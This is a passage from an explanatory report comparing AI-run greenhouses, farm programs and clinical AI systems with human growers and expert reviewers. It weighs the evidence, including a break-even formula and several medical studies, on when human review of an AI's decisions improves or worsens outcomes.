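| 2019–20, cherry tomato | Teams worked remotely alongside their algorithms | €6.86 per m² | €3.10 (growers) | 5 of 5 |
| 2022, lettuce | Teams needed permission for each change and paid for it | €5.93 per m² | €4.64 (organisers) | 1 of 5 |
| 2024, dwarf tomato | Teams had no access, but could request a rescue | €0.34 per m² per day | €0.13 (organisers' algorithm) | 2 of 5, with 1 level |

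Profits in different rows are not comparable, because the prices and the costs included changed too. In the first two editions, the organisers left out the cost of the greenhouse and its equipment, which was the same for everyone, so those profits look high.

### Algorithms with people behind them

Sonoma, the team that beat the growers in 2018, earned 17% more than they did. Its strategy was based on one piece of horticultural knowledge, that light limits the growth of an autumn cucumber crop. The algorithm used the lamps as much as it could and adjusted temperature and carbon dioxide to match. Hemming and colleagues note that the season was too short for the system to learn much by itself, so the team relied on a policy that people had written.

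The other four teams earned less than the growers. iGrow came close with €20.03, while The Croperators made €17.15 and AiCU made €15.10. The last team, deep_greens, made only €7.38. Its algorithm kept the greenhouse very warm, probably to ripen the fruit faster, and the team spent three times as much on heating as the growers. In October the remote connection failed and the plants got very little water for several days, and the harvest never caught up.

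People also made most of the pruning decisions. A cucumber plant sets more fruit than it can feed, so growers remove some young fruit and leaves. Every team except The Croperators used expert rules for leaf pruning. The Croperators lost about 30% of their fruits before harvest, and Hemming and colleagues think the pruning strategy was probably the cause. The growers lost the fewest fruits. This single result is weak evidence, especially as The Croperators also kept carbon dioxide low, but it fits the general pattern that algorithms did better with the climate than with the plants.

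The cherry tomato edition ran from December 2019 to May 2020. Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2020), in *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*, report that all five AI teams made more profit than the growers. Three of the teams were less than 50 cents per square metre ahead, with €3.59, €3.35 and €3.19 against the growers' €3.10. The published profits are €2.86 to €4.29 lower than income minus the listed costs. This gap is about what the young plants would have cost, and the growers come last whether or not it is subtracted.

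The growers produced plenty of tomatoes but spent too much on them. They used the most heat per kilogram, and shortly before the end they doubled the number of stems to get two more clusters of fruit from each. The competition charged for labour by the stem, so this raised their costs more than their income. Everyone knew the cost formula and the price rules in advance. That suits an optimiser, which can use such a formula exactly, better than a grower, whose habits come from years of unpredictable prices.

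This edition provides little evidence about full autonomy, because all five teams kept people in the decision loop. Of the two comparisons, it tested only human augmentation, and people with algorithms beat people without them. No team ran its algorithms without people, so it is unknown what the algorithms would have earned alone.

### Algorithms on their own

For the 2022 lettuce crop, the organisers moved the algorithms to a protected server. Wageningen University & Research's *Familiar face leads ‘Team Koala’ to win the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* (2022) reports that teams needed permission to access their software after the start, and that each access cost them money. The winner, Koala, accessed its software once, to fix a small mistake.

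*Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues, 2023) reports that Koala made €5.93 per square metre and the organisers' reference made €4.64. DigitalCucumbers made €3.39, VeggieMight €2.14 and CVA €1.47, while MondayLettuce lost €0.47.

These figures include a penalty of €1 per square metre for each of the five teams' nine interventions. The organisers set the penalty to discourage interventions, so it may not match the cost of a technician's time. Without it, all five teams would have made a profit, and DigitalCucumbers would also have beaten the reference, earning €6.39. But DigitalCucumbers needed three interventions to earn that much, so the figure does not show what its algorithm would have earned on its own.

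The teams had also grown a practice crop earlier that year. Urban Ag News' *Artificial intelligence can grow a lettuce crop autonomously* (2022) reports that none of them made a profit on it, and that growing lettuces to the right weight took up to three times as much electricity as the reference crop. Even in the second crop, greenhouse staff decided the irrigation and nutrient recipe, so "fully autonomous" meant control of the climate, spacing and harvest date.

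In 2024 the algorithms controlled the watering too. Maree and colleagues locked the teams out on 15 September, twelve days after planting, until the teams' algorithms signalled the harvest. All six algorithms ran for more than two months without crashing. Sensor connections dropped out several times, but the algorithms had fallbacks, such as writing setpoints for the next few days, so a lost connection like the one in 2018 would have done much less harm.

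IDEAS, a team from Zhejiang University in China, made €0.34 per square metre per day. MuGrow made €0.18, Trigger €0.13, Agrifusion €0.12 and Tomatonuts €0.04. The reference compartment made €0.13, but it was run by an algorithm the organisers wrote, so the edition with the most autonomy had no growers for comparison. Maree and colleagues point out that the winner's crop was equivalent to 45 kilograms per square metre per year, while commercial growers of tall cherry tomatoes typically get 30 under lamps. However, the growing systems differed as well as the kind of manager, and the winner's annual figure is scaled up from a single autumn crop.

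### Three interventions and six late harvests

People overruled the algorithms three times in 2024, and the first intervention probably saved a crop. Trigger's algorithm estimated how much water the plants needed from the weight of some pots on a scale. The number of pots on the scale was supposed to change with the spacing, and this caused such a large error that the algorithm stopped watering altogether. Anyone who looked at the scale could have seen the problem, but the algorithm had only the weight, which makes this an example of what Meehl called a "broken leg" case.

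The other two interventions brought the harvest forward. Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025) attributes both to the algorithm miscalculating the date. According to Maree and colleagues, Trigger's software did misread the shades of red in its camera images, but Tomatonuts moved its harvest forward by about ten days because the team feared whitefly damage. The organisers' pest experts did not think there were enough whiteflies to be a risk.

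An earlier harvest was a good idea, although Tomatonuts may have been wrong about the whiteflies. Maree and colleagues later calculated that all six crops were harvested 5 to 11 days too late, including the two that people had harvested earlier than planned. Harvesting earlier would have raised IDEAS's profit by 17% and MuGrow's by 50%.

One likely reason is the rule that a third of the fruit had to be red, which made an early harvest much riskier than a late one. None of the algorithms harvested until at least three-quarters of the fruit was red. The camera also pointed straight down, so it could not capture the lower fruit.

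All five lettuce algorithms had made the same mistake, harvesting between 5 and 9 days after their crop reached its target weight. The organisers harvested theirs one day after it reached that weight.

The harvest date seems a good decision to leave to a reviewer, because it comes up only once per crop and a grower can check the plants by lifting the leaves. At least in a commercial greenhouse, the gain could be large compared with the few minutes' work, since one inspection could settle the date for thousands of plants.

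### The plan a reviewer might have rejected

Growers normally move potted plants apart when their leaves start to overlap, because crowded plants compete for light and grow tall and weak. IDEAS's algorithm kept its pots close together until 20 October, almost seven weeks after planting. By then the plants were so entangled that the staff had trouble separating them.

IDEAS averaged 39.7 pots per square metre. Wageningen's announcement calls this almost twice the density of most other teams, which overstates it. MuGrow and Trigger averaged about 33, and the other three compartments between 23 and 25. The extra pots still account for most of IDEAS's lead, as a simplified version of the profit formula shows:

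$$\text{profit per m}^2\text{ per day}=\frac{G\,\delta}{D}-c$$

*G* is the income from a pot minus the cost of the plant and the pot, *δ* is the average number of pots per square metre, *D* is the number of days and *c* is the daily running cost per square metre. For IDEAS, *G* was €1.05, *D* was 70 and *c* was about €0.25, which gives a profit of about €0.35.

If a cautious grower had reviewed the plan and insisted on the reference's density of 25.3 pots, with everything else the same, the profit would have been €0.13, more than 60% lower. More room would have produced heavier plants, but this would hardly have raised the profit, because the competition paid nothing extra for more than 150 grams of ripe fruit per pot and every compartment was already above that. The plants might also have ripened a little sooner, which this calculation does not include.

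Nobody reviewed the plan, so we can only guess what a reviewer would have done. A reviewer would have had good grounds for rejecting it, because MondayLettuce had planted most densely in the lettuce edition and lost money. But a study published shortly before the tomato trial had found that higher densities could raise the yield, and a reviewer who had read it might have approved the plan.

A reviewer could also have been right to object to the plants' appearance, which the profit formula left out. Shops sell dwarf tomatoes as ornamental plants, and the organisers paid by weight of fruit only because they had no objective way to score looks. Dense planting produced thin stems and unstable plants, and lower leaves turned yellow in several compartments. HortiDaily's *All-or-nothing strategy pays of in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* remarks that the crop "did not look very pretty". Rejecting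 the plan would have been an expensive mistake for a grower selling loose cherry tomatoes, but it might have been sound judgement for one selling gift plants. Such an override is hard to assess until someone has decided what the objective should be.

### How far the competition results reach

Each team had one compartment per edition, so luck could explain much of the difference in results. If all six approaches were equally good, each compartment would be equally likely to finish in any position. At least one of the five teams would then beat the growers' reference compartment five times in six, so Sonoma's win over the growers is weak evidence by itself. All five would beat it one time in six, so the same result in 2019–20 could also be luck. Wide margins are stronger evidence, but the organisers never ran two compartments in the same way to find out how much profits vary by chance.

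A better sign of skill is that Kenneth Tran captained the winning teams in both 2018 and 2022, with different crops and different rules.

The results also depend on prices. Sonoma spent €2.08 more per square metre on electricity than the growers and finished €3.60 ahead. If electricity had cost 2.7 times as much and nothing else had changed, the lead would have vanished. A good algorithm would have used the lamps less at that price, so this sensitivity is a reason to distrust the particular plan more than the method.

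All four editions took place at one well-equipped site, where expert staff handled most of the pest control. In 2018, when small fungal spots appeared in The Croperators' compartment, the team received advice to lower the humidity, which steeply increased its heating use. In 2024 the teams could earn bonus points for choosing biological pest controls each week, but people still had to inspect the plants. Staff also walked through the greenhouses regularly and repaired equipment, and the organisers could approve a rescue if a whole crop was in danger. No one approved the individual decisions, but many people were watching, so the 2024 edition was closer to having a human on the loop than to full autonomy.

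Wageningen planned a fifth edition for 2026, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*.

### AGROS: growers against two algorithms

Wageningen also runs AGROS, a research project with greenhouse companies, which has compared algorithms with growers outside a competition. In *AGROS*, Dieleman, Petropoulou and colleagues describe a trial that grew cucumbers in three identical compartments from January to May 2023. The goal in each compartment was the highest profit, counting only the costs of heat, electricity and carbon dioxide.

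Experienced growers and advisers guided the first compartment. A *digital twin* controlled the second. This is a simulation of the greenhouse and its crop that takes in new measurements during the season. The third had a reinforcement learning controller trained on millions of simulated attempts.

The growers made the highest profit, even though they spent the most. They harvested 119.5 cucumbers per square metre, compared with the 94 they had planned. They also produced the most cucumber per mole of light (a count of the light particles that plants can use), at 24.5 grams, compared with 22.2 for the reinforcement learning controller and 20.1 for the digital twin.

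That figure determines whether the lamps are worth switching on. Dieleman, Elings and colleagues give the costs in a talk about the trial, *Autonomous greenhouse climate and crop control in high wire cucumber*. A mole of lamplight cost 3.3 cents at off-peak electricity prices and 4.4 cents at peak prices. The digital twin's calculations used an assumed yield of 21 grams per mole, worth 3.6 cents. At that yield, lighting at peak prices lost money, so the twin often ran the lamps at half power. The growers assumed 25 grams, worth 4.3 cents, and left the lamps on.

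By this calculation, the growers' peak-time lighting also lost a fraction of a cent per mole. They accepted the loss to keep growth steady, expecting a vigorous crop to repay it later. The digital twin weighed costs against the cucumber harvest predicted for the next two weeks, so its objective did little to favour spending that would pay off later. Dieleman and colleagues call for more research on including long-term effects in the objective.

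The reason the growers' plants performed better is still uncertain. Both algorithms let the temperature vary much more from day to day than the growers did, and the researchers suggest this may have made their plants perform worse. With only three compartments, the growers would also have had a one-in-three chance of coming first by luck alone.

Both algorithms relied on people. People measured the plants by hand and passed the figures to the digital twin so that a faulty sensor would not ruin the trial. The reinforcement learning controller copied the growers' climate settings for the first three weeks and never controlled watering or pruning. It received data on the weather and the greenhouse climate, but not on the crop. The crop's success under those conditions is a good result for the controller, but the trial does not support leaving out the growers.

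A second round, AGROS II, ran from January to May 2026, again with cucumbers in three compartments. According to Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS II takes autonomous growing to the next level* (2026), the experts this time had to propose actions from sensor data on a dashboard before they could go into the greenhouse to check. If they changed their minds, they could explain what they had seen, and the researchers could use the explanation to improve the dashboard. This is a practical way to find out how much local knowledge the sensors miss, and it would work just as well for a reviewer in a distant office.

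Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS II* reports that the digital twin controlled climate and watering effectively, and that the experts' crop yielded about as much as planned. It gives no profit figures, so it does not show whether the algorithms have caught up with the growers since 2023. In the next trial, in 2027, growers will stay in control and use a digital twin to support their daily decisions.

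### Irrigation and nitrogen in open fields

An algorithm has much less data and control in a field than in a greenhouse. A farmer may have only a few soil probes for many hectares, and a reading from a sandy patch is a poor guide to conditions in the clay at the other end. Most of the water in a field comes from the weather, which a greenhouse controller can partly shut out.

Irrigation programs usually keep a running account of how much water the soil has lost. In its simplest form, which ignores run-off and drainage, the account is

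$$D_t=D_{t-1}+E_t-P_t-I_t$$

*D* is the shortage of water in the root zone, *E* is the water that the crop and soil lose to the air, *P* is rain and *I* is irrigation, all in millimetres. The program waters the field when *D* nears the level above which the crop would suffer.

Suppose the shortage is 30 millimetres, the limit is 40, the crop uses 6 a day and the forecast is for 20 millimetres of rain tomorrow. If the program waits and the rain doesn't come, the shortage passes the limit in two days. If it applies 30 millimetres and the rain does come, the soil receives 14 millimetres more than it can hold, and the surplus may wash fertiliser out of the root zone. This risk comes from the forecast, so a better search can't remove it. But the decision comes up every few days, and a farmer who can see the sky has time to change it.

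Automatic irrigation has matched careful manual scheduling under research conditions. In *Canopy temperature based system effectively schedules and controls center pivot irrigation of cotton*, O'Shaughnessy and Evett (2010) tested a sprinkler system in Texas that watered cotton automatically whenever the leaves had been too warm for too long. Yields were not significantly different from those on plots that researchers irrigated according to soil moisture measured by hand. This is a stricter test than a comparison with ordinary farm practice, since few farmers measure their soil so thoroughly.

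Sela, van Es and colleagues (2016) compared farmers' nitrogen fertiliser rates with those of a program that combines a soil and crop model with recent weather, in *Adapt-N Outperforms Grower-Selected Nitrogen Rates in Northeast and Midwestern United States Strip Trials*. In 113 trials on farms in New York and Iowa, some strips of maize received the program's rate and others the farmer's. The program used 34% less nitrogen on average with no significant loss of yield, and profits rose by $65 per hectare. The team included the program's developers, but they measured yield by harvest weight, which is less open to bias than opinion.

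A program can improve on a farmer's nitrogen rate more easily than it can find the best one. Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues (2020), in *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools' performance across eight US midwest corn belt states*, compared 31 recommendation methods with the most profitable rate at each of 49 sites, calculated afterwards from test plots. Only ten methods correlated with that rate even weakly, and none was reliable everywhere. If farmers tend to apply too much, as the Mexican maize farmers did with urea, a program can save them money by recommending less, even if it predicts poorly how much each field needs.

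Both nitrogen studies tested models and rules from before the current generation of AI. Better models may make better use of the data, but they will have the same shortage of measurements until there are more sensors in the soil.

### Driverless tractors and sprayers

A mistake by an irrigation program can spoil a crop. A driverless tractor can also run someone over, so the law on driverless field machines deals mostly with people's safety in the field, and much less with whether the machine does the right thing for the crop.

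Manufacturers must comply with the European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, from 20 January 2027. Until then the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies, and its rules for mobile machines are written for ones with a driver, whether on board, on foot or using a remote control. The new regulation allows machines that work without a driver's constant attention, but they must either stay inside an area surrounded by protective barriers or sensors, or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles.

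Where supervision is relevant to the machine, the regulation also requires a human on the loop, with a way to supervise the machine from a distance. The supervisor must receive an accurate picture of what the machine is doing and a warning when a dangerous situation calls for action. The supervisor's controls may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is off. On sprayers, the operator must also be able to stop the pesticide immediately from the operating position.

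California has taken a stricter approach. Section 3441 of its workplace safety code required an operator at the controls of any farm machine moving under its own power. One exception covered machines that follow a furrow at no more than two miles an hour, but the operator still had to stay within ten feet of the controls. Monarch Tractor, which makes electric tractors that can drive themselves, asked for a change to the rule, but the state's safety standards board refused in June 2022.

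Neither rule requires expert review in the sense used for insulin or sepsis. A supervisor who watches for people in the tractor's path may know nothing about weeds, and can let the machine spray the wrong dose on the wrong field without breaking either rule. A farm that wants an agronomist to check the dose, preferably before the tank is filled, has to arrange that separately.

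## Whether expert review improves decisions

A farm that pays an agronomist to check its sprayer's doses, or a hospital that has doctors approve an AI system's treatment plans, expects better decisions than the system would make alone. Whether review improves decisions depends on how often the reviewer corrects a wrong decision and how often the reviewer makes a correct one worse.

### The break-even point

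Suppose that a system's decisions are wrong at rate *e*. A reviewer corrects a wrong decision with probability *d* and spoils a right one with probability *f*. After review, the share of right decisions is

$$(1-e)(1-f)+e\,d$$

Without review it is 1 − *e*. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

$$e\,d>(1-e)\,f \qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad f<\frac{e\,d}{1-e}$$

A reviewer who improves a system's decisions can start to make them worse as the system gets better, even if the reviewer performs the same. For example, if 200 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a reviewer who corrects half of all errors fixes 100. The benefit disappears if the reviewer also makes 100 of the 800 right decisions wrong (12.5%). If only 50 decisions are wrong, the reviewer fixes 25, and the benefit disappears at 25 of the other 950 (about 2.6%). With 10 wrong decisions, the limit is about 0.5%.

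The same condition gives the lowest error rate at which a particular reviewer is still useful:

$$e>\frac{f}{d+f}$$

A reviewer who corrects half of a system's errors but overturns 5% of its correct decisions reduces errors overall only if the system is wrong more than about 9% of the time.

To correct an error, a reviewer must notice it and then choose the right replacement. A reviewer who notices 70% of errors and chooses correctly for 70% of those corrects only 49% of all errors (*d* = 49%). Choosing is easier when stopping the action is a safe answer, as it usually is for a tenfold overdose.

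As with the broken legs, whether review helps can depend on how severe the errors are. If the errors a reviewer fixes do ten times as much harm on average as those the reviewer introduces, the limit on *f* is ten times higher, at about 26% for a system that is wrong 5% of the time. Most studies of review do not report how severe the errors were, so a finding that review lowered accuracy does not establish that it did more harm than good.

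The values of *d* and *f* are not fixed either. As a system improves, its remaining errors tend to be subtler, and a reviewer who has approved 99 good decisions in a row may look less closely at the next one. Both effects lower *d*.

The rate at which experts accept a system's recommendations does not show how many errors they fixed or how many they introduced, because it counts both kinds of change the same way. This applies to the Chinese doctors' 98.9% acceptance rate for insulin doses and to physicians' agreement with an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah.

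### The average over 106 experiments

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, with 370 measured effects. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The researchers compared the combination with whichever did better alone, using Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation.

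| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two (*g*, 95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| AI better than people | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creating content | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |

Combinations of people and AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). So the AI usually improved people's results, but when the AI alone performed better than people alone, adding people usually made the results worse. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what a reviewer does when approving a recommendation.

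One research team used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. For every hundred reviews, they changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, 17 points more than the AI alone. Thomas Malone, a co-author of the meta-analysis, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

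The average probably makes combinations of people and AI look slightly worse than they are. The optimizer's curse slightly inflates the baseline, which is the better of two measured scores. Many participants were also students or online workers, who knew less about the task than a specialist reviewer would. But the experiments predate today's models. AI now beats people at more tasks, and adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better than the person.

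Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that this is because most participants had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 papers had a condition that gave this feedback.

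With feedback, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12, 95% interval −0.28 to 0.34). Without feedback, they tended to do worse (*g* = −0.17, interval −0.37 to 0.00). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without), though only 24 effects involved both feedback and explanations.

Feedback looks promising, but there is little evidence for it. No experiment in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that made combining easier. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with results for each decision, and found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had useful signals. That improves the combined score, but a reviewer who learns mainly to follow the AI adds little to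 what it already provides.

### When the reviewer knows more than the system

Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, tested physician review of an AI system that was weaker than the physicians. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, and doctors combine it with nerve tests to find out why a patient is weak or numb. The trial randomised 200 patients at an Israeli hospital. For half, AI agents built on a ChatGPT-4o-class model drafted the report and a physician revised it, while for the other half a physician wrote the report without AI.

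Three specialists scored the quality of each report from 0 to 1 without knowing its source. The AI drafts averaged 0.70 and the revised versions 0.94, so review improved the drafts considerably. But reports that physicians wrote without AI also averaged 0.94. The physicians rated the system 1.7 out of 5 for ease of use and 1.7 for reducing their workload.

The AI correctly told normal from abnormal tests in 93 of its 100 patients but made more errors on the details. Its drafts were nearly three times as long as the physicians' reports, so the scorers could probably guess which ones the AI wrote. Stronger models have since replaced the one in the trial, so the break-even point will have changed.

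In their 2023 working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how much reviewers benefit from information the AI lacks. They had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. The history improved the radiologists' readings, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

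The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as an independent opinion, although both judgments were based on the same image. If a rib casts a shadow that resembles a tumour, the radiologist and the AI may both mistake it for one, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. The experiment is evidence for having a reviewer who knows the patient's history, but the radiologists who had this knowledge combined it poorly with the AI's prediction.

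### When the system is already better

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 pictures of eardrums. Three months later, they diagnosed the same pictures again with an AI's answers beside them. Across the 1,300 readings, 384 diagnoses changed from wrong to right and 46 from right to wrong.

Those figures count changes to the clinicians' own first answers, so they measure how much the AI helped the clinicians, not whether review improved the AI's answers. The AI alone was right on 95 of the 100 pictures. With its help, the professors were right on 89.7%, the senior residents on 93.8% and the junior residents on 86.6%.

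The published counts also make it possible to work out what the clinicians did to the AI's answers, apart from a few cases that could fall either way:

| Readers | AI errors they corrected | Right AI answers they spoiled | Most they could spoil and still break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 11 of 15 (73%) | 27 of 285 (9.5%) | 3.9% |
| 5 senior residents | 14–17 of 25 (56–68%) | 20–23 of 475 (4.2–4.8%) | 2.9–3.6% |
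| 5 junior residents | 8–10 of 25 (32–40%) | 50–52 of 475 (10.5–10.9%) | 1.7–2.1% |

The professors were the best at catching the AI's errors, but they rejected so many correct answers that their review still lowered its score. Across all the clinicians, the AI alone would have been right in 64 more readings than it was after review. In about a third of the cases where a clinician replaced a correct AI answer with a wrong one, the same clinician had given the correct answer three months earlier, before seeing the AI's. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary inconsistency between readings.

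The comparison favours the AI in several ways. Two ear specialists labelled the pictures, and the AI had learned from thousands of their labels, so some of the clinicians' "errors" may be reasonable differences of opinion. The team had excluded every picture on which the specialists disagreed. The clinicians saw one still image with no history and typically spent three seconds on it, whereas a doctor who has just examined a child with a fever would have far more to add.

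Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a larger gap between machine and doctor. It announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that asks questions about a simulated patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the answers arrive. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult published cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

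*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reported a fourfold advantage for the system over experienced physicians. In the *Science* results, the ratio is 3.8 against physicians without references and 2.3 against those with them. Much of the original gap therefore came from the physicians' lack of references.

All these comparisons are between the system and physicians working without it, so the study doesn't show whether having physicians review its diagnoses would help. The formula gives a rough idea of how good a reviewer would have to be. If physicians corrected the system's errors as often as they solved cases with references, *d* would be 36%, and they would have to change fewer than 7.4% of its right answers to wrong ones for review to help. The 36% is probably too high, because the cases the system got wrong are likely to be harder than average.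 Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but it too will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

### A test that removed too much at once

In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) reported that performance fell substantially when they removed experts from a system that helps write clinical guidelines. In the full version, pairs of AI agents search for studies, choose which to include, extract the data and judge the evidence. An AI reviewer flags disagreements between them for a specialist to settle, and the specialist also checks the most important steps. The researchers tested the system on 12 questions from British eye-care guidelines.

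Without the experts, the system found 80% of the relevant studies instead of 89%. Its agreement with the official ratings of the evidence fell from 86% to 69%, and the number of its 12 draft recommendations that exactly matched the official ones fell from ten to six.

But the stripped-down version also lacked the AI reviewer, the second agent at each step, and the AI assistant that carried out the experts' instructions. Part of the fall may therefore come from having one AI opinion instead of two. A version with the pairs of agents and the AI reviewer, but no people, would have separated the effects.

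Some details do suggest that the experts contributed. When the agents disagreed about whether to include an article, the experts' ruling matched the original guideline in 21 of 22 cases. The single agent also tended to rate a trial as low-risk because the report mentioned sealed envelopes, while experts noticed that the report never explained how the trial had assigned patients to groups. Reviewers need this ability to notice omissions when a system lacks local knowledge.

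### Choosing between radiotherapy plans

Most of these tests concern diagnoses, which a system gets right or wrong. Radiotherapy planning is closer to the greenhouse and insulin problems, because a program searches for the best of many possible actions. The beams must give the tumour enough radiation to kill it while sparing the organs around it, such as the bladder and rectum when the tumour is in the prostate. A planner sets target doses and weights them by importance, an optimiser searches for beam settings that meet the targets as closely as possible, and the planner adjusts the weights until the trade-off looks acceptable. A physician then approves the plan.

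In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2021, McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues tested machine-made treatment plans for prostate cancer in a Canadian hospital. Their program learned from earlier patients' plans. For each patient, the treating physician compared the program's plan with a human planner's, without knowing which was which, and chose one. The first 50 comparisons used past patients, so the choice did not affect their treatment. In the next 50, the patient received the chosen plan.

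| | Past patients | Patients awaiting treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plans that physicians found acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine plans that physicians chose | 83% | 61% |

Physicians found nearly as many machine plans acceptable when treating real patients as in a simulated test, but chose them much less often. Distrust of machines is unlikely to explain the drop, since the physicians did not know which plan the machine had made. They may have looked harder at small differences when the choice affected a patient, or the human planners may have taken more care. In either case, the simulated test alone would have overstated how readily physicians would use the system.

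The trial measured the reviewers' preference, so it doesn't show whether the physicians chose better in the second phase. One acceptable plan may give a slightly lower dose to the bladder and another a slightly lower dose to the rectum, and it could take years of follow-up on many patients to find out which plan was better.

Radiotherapy is nevertheless well suited to expert review. Each patient has only a few plans, reviewers usually have days to check them, and the physician can see the predicted dose to every organ before treatment starts. Physicists can also recalculate or measure the dose to confirm that the machine will deliver it as planned. Few of these advantages apply to a sepsis recommendation, and nobody at the bedside can check its predicted effect on survival.

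Newer systems automate more of the planner's work. *Automated radiotherapy treatment planning guided by GPT-4Vision*, from 2024, describes a language model that assesses the dose a plan would give and adjusts the optimiser's weights. Its plans for past patients matched or improved on the clinical ones by the usual dose measures. In online adaptive radiotherapy, software redraws the organs and calculates a new plan while the patient lies on the treatment table, and the staff choose between the new plan and the original. They have minutes instead of days to review a plan, so evidence from unhurried review may not apply here.

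### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence should have prevailed. It lowers *d*, because a biased reviewer lets errors through. The opposite fault, rejecting good advice, raises *f*. The same person can show both. In the ear study, the professors rejected many of the AI's correct answers but also changed some of their own correct diagnoses to wrong ones it had suggested.

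In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (*Radiology*, 2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to put breast X-rays into standard risk categories. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Error rate above which they would improve on the AI |
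|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The last column shows the break-even error rate calculated from their results. Even the most experienced group would have improved an AI's decisions only if the AI was wrong more than 28% of the time, and no hospital would knowingly buy an AI with that error rate. Experience more than doubled the share of errors that radiologists corrected but hardly changed how often they replaced a correct suggestion with a wrong one.

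These figures exaggerate the problem for some purposes, because the radiologists had to match an exact category. A reading one category away counted as wrong even if the patient would have received the same care. A very experienced radiologist might also have missed some of these categories without any suggestion, so bias does not explain every failure.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers also need to stay good at the task, and they may get less practice if they let a machine do it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for a loss of skill in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Their 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covers four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen.

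The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without the AI. In the three months before the AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully when there were none. But the study did not assign doctors or patients to AI at random, and the centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures, so a change of habit seems more likely than a loss of ability, and may be easier to reverse.

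Either change would lower a reviewer's *d* just when the system's few remaining errors are hardest to spot. It would also make doctors less able to take over when the software fails. A hospital that relies on them to do so needs to know how well they perform without the software, and can find out only by having them work without it occasionally.

Trainees may be at more risk, since they could start reviewing a machine's output before they have learned the task. Yi and colleagues raise this possibility for ear doctors but could not test it. The junior residents in their study needed the AI most and were the worst at correcting its errors.

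### Remedies

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar methods in *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment in which 199 people chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. Making people think first reduced their acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants disliked the methods that worked best, which is a problem for people who review cases all day.

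*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found no clear benefit from having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing an AI's opinion. It gave 70 clinicians difficult cases and a language model that compared its diagnosis with theirs. Clinicians who committed first averaged 82%, those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those with ordinary reference tools averaged 75%. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The AI alone scored 90%, so there was no sign that clinicians improved on it in either order.

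Committing to an answer before seeing the system's advice may help reviewers keep a right answer when the advice is bad, but it can also make them defend a wrong one. It also requires them to do the whole task themselves, which removes much of the saving the system was meant to bring.

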